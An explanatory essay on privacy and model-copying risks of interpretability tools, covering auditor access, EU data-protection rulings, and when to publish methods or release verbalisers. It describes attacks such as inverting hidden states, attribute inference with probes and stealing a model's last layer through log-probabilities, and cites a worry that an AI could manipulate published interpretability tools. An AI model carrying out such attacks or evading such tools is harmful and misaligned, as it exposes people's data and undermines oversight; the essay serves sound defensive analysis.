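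This falls far short of a method for removing Maria's details from a model. The openings of famous books appear many times in training data, while a private person's details may appear once. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without steering can still try to extract the memorised text.

### Giving outside auditors access

Auditors often need the kind of access that privacy protections restrict. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that an auditor who sees only a model's outputs can miss serious failures. Gradients let the auditor search much more efficiently for inputs that cause harmful behaviour, activations let the auditor study what the model represents, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities the model doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation,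 training details and the company's own test results.

The same access would help an attacker. Someone who leaves with the weights can use them to reconstruct inputs from any hidden states that leak later, and gradients can speed up copying the model. Casper and colleagues respond that companies can let auditors run white-box tests through an interface without handing over the weights, have them work on site in a secure room, and legally bind them to confidentiality.

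An interface only helps if the company controls what it returns. If it gives auditors raw hidden states for customers' messages, it exposes those customers even though the company keeps the weights. Many white-box tests would work just as well on public or invented text, which removes this risk. When an audit does need real messages, the auditor can often export totals and a few checked examples without the activations.

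*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time for testing. It argues that technical measures and safeguards used in other industries can probably manage the security risks. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has promoted secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor. Running an audit inside one can keep the company's weights from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the company. The results can still contain personal data, so somebody has to check them before sharing them.

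### What the law asks for

A lender can't solve the problem by refusing to explain its decisions. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Allana and colleagues say these rights drive much of the demand for explanation methods. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems.

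In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified the GDPR duty to explain automated decisions, in a case about a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company has to explain, in a form the person can understand, how it used their data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

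This leaves some room to protect privacy. Maria can understand that a higher income would have changed the decision without seeing scores to several decimal places or values copied from another applicant's file. Rounding the answer also gives someone trying to copy the model less information about its decision boundary, though it may make the answer less useful to Maria if she was close to approval.

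Data protection law also pushes companies to reveal less. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The Board is more cautious than Hamburg's commissioner. It says regulators have to decide case by case, and a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training subjects' personal data from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

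The Board lists membership inference, attribute inference, inversion and reconstruction among the attacks that a company's tests may need to cover, and it expects the company to document the tests. Testing only the model's ordinary answers would be incomplete if customers also receive explanations or activations. Neither the Board's opinion nor Hamburg's settles the status of vectors computed from a new user's message.

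A September 2025 ruling by the Court of Justice is more relevant to those vectors. In a dispute between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the court held that data with names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for every recipient. Its status depends partly on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people. A database company that stores a clinic's embeddings and can query the same embedding model may well have such means, since vec2text recovered most patients' names from short hospital notes.

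In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR and postponing the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. Anyone relying on either law needs to check the version in force.

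## Deciding whether to publish a method or release a tool

Access controls, deletion and noise protect data only while a company controls what it holds. The company gives up that control when it publishes a method or offers a trained tool for download. Interpretability researchers have debated when this is too risky since at least 2022, but they have mostly asked whether a better understanding of AI models will help people build more powerful ones. They say little about people whose data might be exposed or companies whose models might be copied. Some of their arguments also apply to privacy and copying, but others would lead to the wrong conclusions there.

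### The debate over capabilities

Soares (2023), in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, wants interpretability research to grow but urges researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He expects that any understanding deep enough to make AI safe would produce serious capability improvements along the way, so the field would have to become private before it reached its goal. He would like a network across organisations whose members share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to build stronger systems. In 2023 he guessed that the field wasn't yet close to such insights, and he thought it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

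Several commenters objected to the drawbacks of secrecy. One argued that much of interpretability is building tools, which improve because thousands of people use and fix them. This commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily inspect their own models. Another worried that only cautious researchers would hold back, so people who expect no problems would make the fastest progress.

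In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn argues that interpretability mostly helps the people trying to make AI safe. He borrows an idea from biosecurity, where a vaccine against a whole family of viruses helps defenders far more than attackers. If a tool makes a network easy to read, people can immediately act on what they learn, for example by turning off a dangerous system, but someone who wants a stronger system still has to invent the improvement. Hobbhahn adds that researchers can use such tools on small models or during training, before deployment. He also thinks that making AI safe requires understanding it in detail, whereas people can make it more capable by trial and error.

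One commenter replied that the answer depends on how much useful information the tool gives, how capable the model is, and how well its developers have secured it. The commenter feared that a powerful AI trained on the internet would know how a published tool worked and how to manipulate it. Hobbhahn conceded that understanding one phenomenon very well might give defenders almost no advantage.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) conclude that researchers have to decide case by case, weighing how much the work helps safety against how much it helps capabilities. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But two papers on new model designs had cited as a core motivation Anthropic's work on induction heads, the parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text.

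Hobbhahn and Chan treat publication as a series of steps rather than a yes-or-no choice. Researchers can share a draft with a few trusted people, post it on a specialist forum, put a paper online, or submit it to a conference. Hobbhahn and Chan would at first share work with high potential to advance AI capabilities only with trusted people. They advise caution by default, because nobody can take an idea back once it is online. They think foundational insights into how networks work carry the most risk, and detection methods, such as probes, carry less.

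Several other researchers who gave their opinions saw little need for special caution. One, identified only as Richard, thought it straightforwardly good to publish almost all interpretability research. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, said that the field needs many more people and that "do no harm" is an unrealistically high standard. Before publishing, he would still ask whether a result directly helps capabilities researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models. Stephen Casper pointed out that making a model more interpretable often makes it perform worse. He and Nanda both thought that researchers should usually avoid work that is too risky to publish.

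In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, McKernon and Shovelain (2023) want more caution than this, and suggest that researchers choose safer topics or share risky results only with selected people. But they acknowledge that if safety-minded people left the field, commercial researchers might do the same work less carefully.

There is now more evidence that interpretability can improve AI models. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts lists several examples, including a better image classifier in 2013 and newer language model designs that built on the discovery of induction heads. He uses them to answer people who think the field has achieved little, but they also make it harder to argue that publishing interpretability research has no effect on capabilities.

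### What carries over to privacy and copying

Work that poses little risk of advancing capabilities can still pose a high risk to privacy, and the reverse is also possible. Hobbhahn and Chan consider probes fairly safe, presumably because learning that a model represents a user's sex seldom helps anyone build a better model. But running a probe for sex on activations from a stranger's text is an attribute-inference attack. A new theory of how networks store information might be risky for capabilities without exposing anyone's data. Reviewers who considered only capabilities could therefore approve the probe without further scrutiny and hold back the theory.

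Hobbhahn's argument that defenders benefit first doesn't apply here either. Someone who has stolen activations can use a verbaliser on them immediately. The company that stores the activations can use one to check what they reveal, but it then has to delete them or restrict access, which is more work than the attacker has to do. A patient whose medical note produced the activations can't use the verbaliser to protect herself.

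His claim that capabilities research doesn't need interpretability has a closer parallel in privacy, where attackers can recover a sentence without understanding how a model represents it. SIPIT does this by testing candidate tokens, and a trained inversion model does it by learning from examples. Attackers would still have both methods even if researchers kept every verbaliser secret.

The warning that publication is permanent applies fully here. So does the argument that tools improve through use, although a better tool helps attackers as well as auditors.

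Hobbhahn and Chan also recommend keeping some safety tests in reserve, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. Privacy tests need the same precaution, so a defence that its developers tuned against one attack, as in *DeepLeak*, should also be tested against a different one.

The harms and benefits also fall on different people. Researchers who speed up dangerous AI by publishing a result face the danger along with everyone else, but if a tool exposes Maria's biopsy, the researchers get the credit for the tool and Maria suffers the harm without having had any say. This is a good reason to have someone other than the tool's developers review it.

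### How a risk catalogue treats misuse

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) is a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards, particularly under the EU's AI Act. It lists "Misuse of interpretability techniques" as a risk. Its examples are finding and weakening the neurons that encode safety-related features, and using knowledge of a model's internals to design adversarial attacks. The entry doesn't mention recovering a user's text, inferring membership or copying a model, though the catalogue has a separate section on privacy.

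Gipiškis and colleagues include in their list of protective measures a dashboard that shows a model's internal state, including how it represents the user. The dashboard could help a user notice that the model represents her as a native Russian speaker. If her employer could see it, he could use it for attribute inference. Gipiškis and colleagues mention the option of letting only the user see the dashboard, but they intend this to give the user an advantage over the model, not to keep other people out. They do warn that some protective measures can create new risks.

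By design, the entry gives no advice on when to use a measure, and it doesn't rank the risks. So it reminds a reviewer to think about misuse but doesn't help much with the decision.

### What an attacker gains from publication

Publishing a method or tool raises the risk only if it gives attackers something they lack. They may be missing the idea, a working tool, or access to the model's internals.

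Keeping an idea secret often achieves little, because several groups tend to have it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Chalnev independently developed a very similar pair of models at about the same time, one to describe activations and one to rebuild them. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023. If Anthropic had withheld the paper, others would probably still have had the method within months.

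Researchers have also found serious attacks without any interpretability tool. Vec2text needs only an embedding model that the attacker can run, and the attack on the last layer of commercial language models needed only the services' ordinary features. Carlini and colleagues note that Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness at about the same time. Withholding interpretability papers would not have prevented either attack. But nobody could have developed attacks on explanations before the explanation methods existed.

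This evidence is skewed because it includes only published discoveries. Criminals who find an attack have good reason to keep it secret, and attacks that nobody has thought of can't be counted. It is therefore hard to say how often a paper gives attackers an idea they wouldn't otherwise have had.

Carlini and colleagues thought of the last-layer attack in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. A paper that demonstrates an attack on a real service therefore gives attackers the idea and also shows them that it is worth trying.

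For attacks on hidden states, access is usually the main obstacle. Someone who reads the paper on SIPIT, or a paper on verbalisers, still needs the model's weights and someone else's hidden states. But when a service already returns explanations or log-probabilities, every customer has the access that an attack needs. Publishing a method then makes a bigger difference, because the idea may be all that attackers are missing.

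A finished tool helps attackers more than a description does because it saves them money and, above all, work. The main stage of training Anthropic's autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at a rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Many criminals could afford this, but far fewer could prepare the training data and fix a training run that started producing garbled text.

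A laboratory test of marginal leakage can miss how many more people could exploit stolen data once a tool is released. Suppose 100 people have obtained stolen activations and only 20 of them could train an inversion model. Those 20 might learn nothing new from a free verbaliser, so a test against a skilled attacker would put its marginal leakage at zero. But the other 80 could now learn something about the messages behind the activations, so five times as many people could exploit the theft. A reviewer should therefore compare the tool with what a skilled attacker can already do and with what someone who only runs other people's software can do.

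The second comparison depends on what is already public. Anthropic has released verbalisers for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, so another of similar quality for either model would add little, while the first verbaliser for a model without one could add much more.

People can also adapt a released tool to new purposes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained their verbaliser to answer specific questions about activations, and it did better than a model without earlier training in turning activations into text. However, a simpler form of earlier training that took less compute often worked about as well, so an attacker wouldn't need the released verbaliser to make a question-answering tool.

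### Anthropic's release of autoencoders for open models

In May 2026 Anthropic published its work on natural language autoencoders, along with the training code and trained autoencoders for several open-weight models. It did not release the autoencoders it had trained for Claude. The announcement says the release should help other researchers develop and try out the method. It doesn't explain why the Claude versions are private or set out a policy for other interpretability tools. This release is only a precedent, and reviewers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have to follow their own company's rules.

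Anthropic may have kept the Claude versions of the autoencoders private because of how they are built. Both parts of an autoencoder are fine-tuned copies of all or some of the model it describes, so publishing the Claude versions would have meant publishing something close to Claude itself. Because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights secret, it would have had to withhold these autoencoders even if it saw no risk to anyone's privacy. Readers can therefore infer little from the decision about how Anthropic weighs the privacy of people whose messages go through open models.

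Anthropic also worked with Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, on a public demonstration. Neuronpedia offers researchers automated access to autoencoders for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default, each user can make 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each. Maria's nine-token sentence would take one request, and a 2,000-token medical record would take 125, or just over an hour.

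Neuronpedia set the limit so that everyone could get a turn, and it invites researchers who need more access to ask for it. The limit does little to protect privacy, since anyone can download the autoencoders and run them without the limit.

The chat version of the demonstration is safer than the download in one respect. Visitors already know what the text says because they type it in themselves, and the site computes the activations. With the downloaded verbaliser, someone can feed in activations from a message they have never seen. A company that hosts such a tool can keep this protection by accepting only text. However, a clinic employee who pasted in a patient's note would be sending it to the website.

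Anthropic also doesn't control what others add to the release. Anyone can use its code to train new autoencoders, and Neuronpedia accepts them from outside contributors. Verbalisers can repeat facts from their own training, so an autoencoder that somebody later trained on private records could reveal them. Even a careful check of the original autoencoders wouldn't cover that risk.

### Warning companies before publishing an attack

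Carlini and colleagues built a working version of the last-layer attack in November 2023. In December they warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked on them. They then waited 90 days, the standard period in computer security. Google changed its service after that period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. The team published after both changes.

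"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes attacks on OpenAI's models that the researchers ran with the company's permission. They deleted the resulting data afterwards. At OpenAI's request, the paper omits the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. It includes the widths of three older models because OpenAI had already retired them.

OpenAI and Google responded by limiting requests that both adjust the scores of chosen tokens and ask for log-probabilities. The attack is still possible without that combination, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs ten times as much. At that rate, finding the width of the most expensive model they tested would cost about $8,000 instead of $800. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the scores, so its models weren't vulnerable.

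Carlini and colleagues hoped that publishing early would help companies design safer services. They also argue that the weakness existed whether or not they reported it, and that malicious actors would probably find such a simple attack themselves. The second team's discovery supports this last claim. Their case for publishing is convincing here because the companies had time to make changes first and the paper revealed very little about any current model.

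Log-probabilities still leaked information after the changes. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) later showed that 20 log-probabilities from a single response reveal the numerical precision a model uses. It found, for example, that GPT-4 computed its logits as 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o as 16-bit ones. A model's precision is a minor secret, but the result shows that a company has to keep reviewing what its service returns as new attacks appear, even after it has blocked a known one.

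Advance warning works best when a few companies can solve the problem by changing their services. It helps much less against attacks on vectors that people have already stored. Developers of embedding models can't alter the databases their customers have built, and developers of open-weight models can't change copies that people have downloaded. In these cases, a 90-day warning mainly gives users whom researchers can reach time to delete their vectors or restrict access to them. The warning is still worth giving, but researchers shouldn't expect anyone to fix the underlying weakness.

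### Choosing between a paper, a download, a hosted feature and limited sharing

A trained tool can be harder to control than a paper because people can run it immediately and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this problem for advanced open-weight models. Nobody can recall the weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards with a little further training. Licences are also hard to enforce. The paper cites reports that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

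A verbaliser for an open model is also a set of downloadable weights, so the same reasoning applies. A licence that banned people from reading strangers' activations would mostly deter honest users. Özcan and colleagues recommend opening access in tiers, based on how well developers have demonstrated safety.

None of this research tests the four options against each other, so the ratings in the table and the decisions that follow it are an analysis based on the evidence so far.

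| Option | Benefit | Marginal leakage | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Other researchers can check the method and build on it | Low if an attack needs a model's internals; higher if any customer of an existing service could carry it out | No |
| Trained tool to download | Auditors and researchers can use it without training their own | Often low for skilled attackers; higher for people who can only run existing software | No |
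| Hosted feature | People can use it without technical skill or powerful computers | Depends on what it returns; potentially highest for a closed model's internals | It can stop future use but can't recover saved results |
| Sharing with a few vetted people | Outsiders can find problems before a wider release | Low unless someone passes the tool on | Partly, if the recipients delete their copies |

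The company in the earlier example has a closed language model and is considering whether to publish a paper about its method, release a verbaliser for somebody else's open-weight model, or show customers which features their text activates in the company's own model.

The company should publish the paper, because readers would still need to build the tool and obtain activations, and earlier papers describe similar methods. Before publication, it should replace any real users' messages in the examples with invented ones. If the method also works as an attack on a service that people use, the company should warn the provider first and give it time to respond. The decision would be harder if customers could use the paper to extract data from a service and no fix was available. In that case, the company might reasonably leave out some details.

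The company should probably release the verbaliser too, but in stages. It could first share it with a few outside researchers and ask them to try to extract its training data. They should also compare its answers with those based on text rebuilt from the same activations. If the developers trained the verbaliser only on public text and it adds little to what rebuilt text reveals, the benefit to auditors justifies a public release. Attackers who can train an inversion model would gain little, though less skilled attackers would gain something.

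The company should not release the verbaliser if it repeats private records from its training data, or if it reliably reveals personal traits that attackers couldn't get from rebuilt text or existing tools. The company should also find out how people use the open model. If a popular phone app sends the model's hidden states to a server, a leak from that server could expose many people to anyone with the verbaliser. In that case, the company should warn the app's developer before releasing the tool and consider offering only a hosted version that accepts text.

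Of the three options, only showing customers feature activations would give outsiders new information about the inside of the closed model. The company can switch this access off, but that wouldn't recover the thousands of results that someone trying to copy the model could collect before the company noticed. The company should therefore finish a small trial before offering access to all customers.

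For the trial, the company could compute the features in a separate run that contains only the customer's own text, so another business's confidential instructions couldn't leak into them. But the features wouldn't show how those instructions affected the answer the customer received. The company could also show the names of the few strongest features instead of exact activations, which would give someone trying to copy the model less information per request.

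During the trial, the company should also test how much the features help someone copy the model. If they greatly reduce the number of queries a copier needs, the company should limit access to vetted auditors. If they make little difference, and tests for membership inference and hidden instructions also find little extra leakage, it can open access to more customers while continuing to limit and monitor requests.
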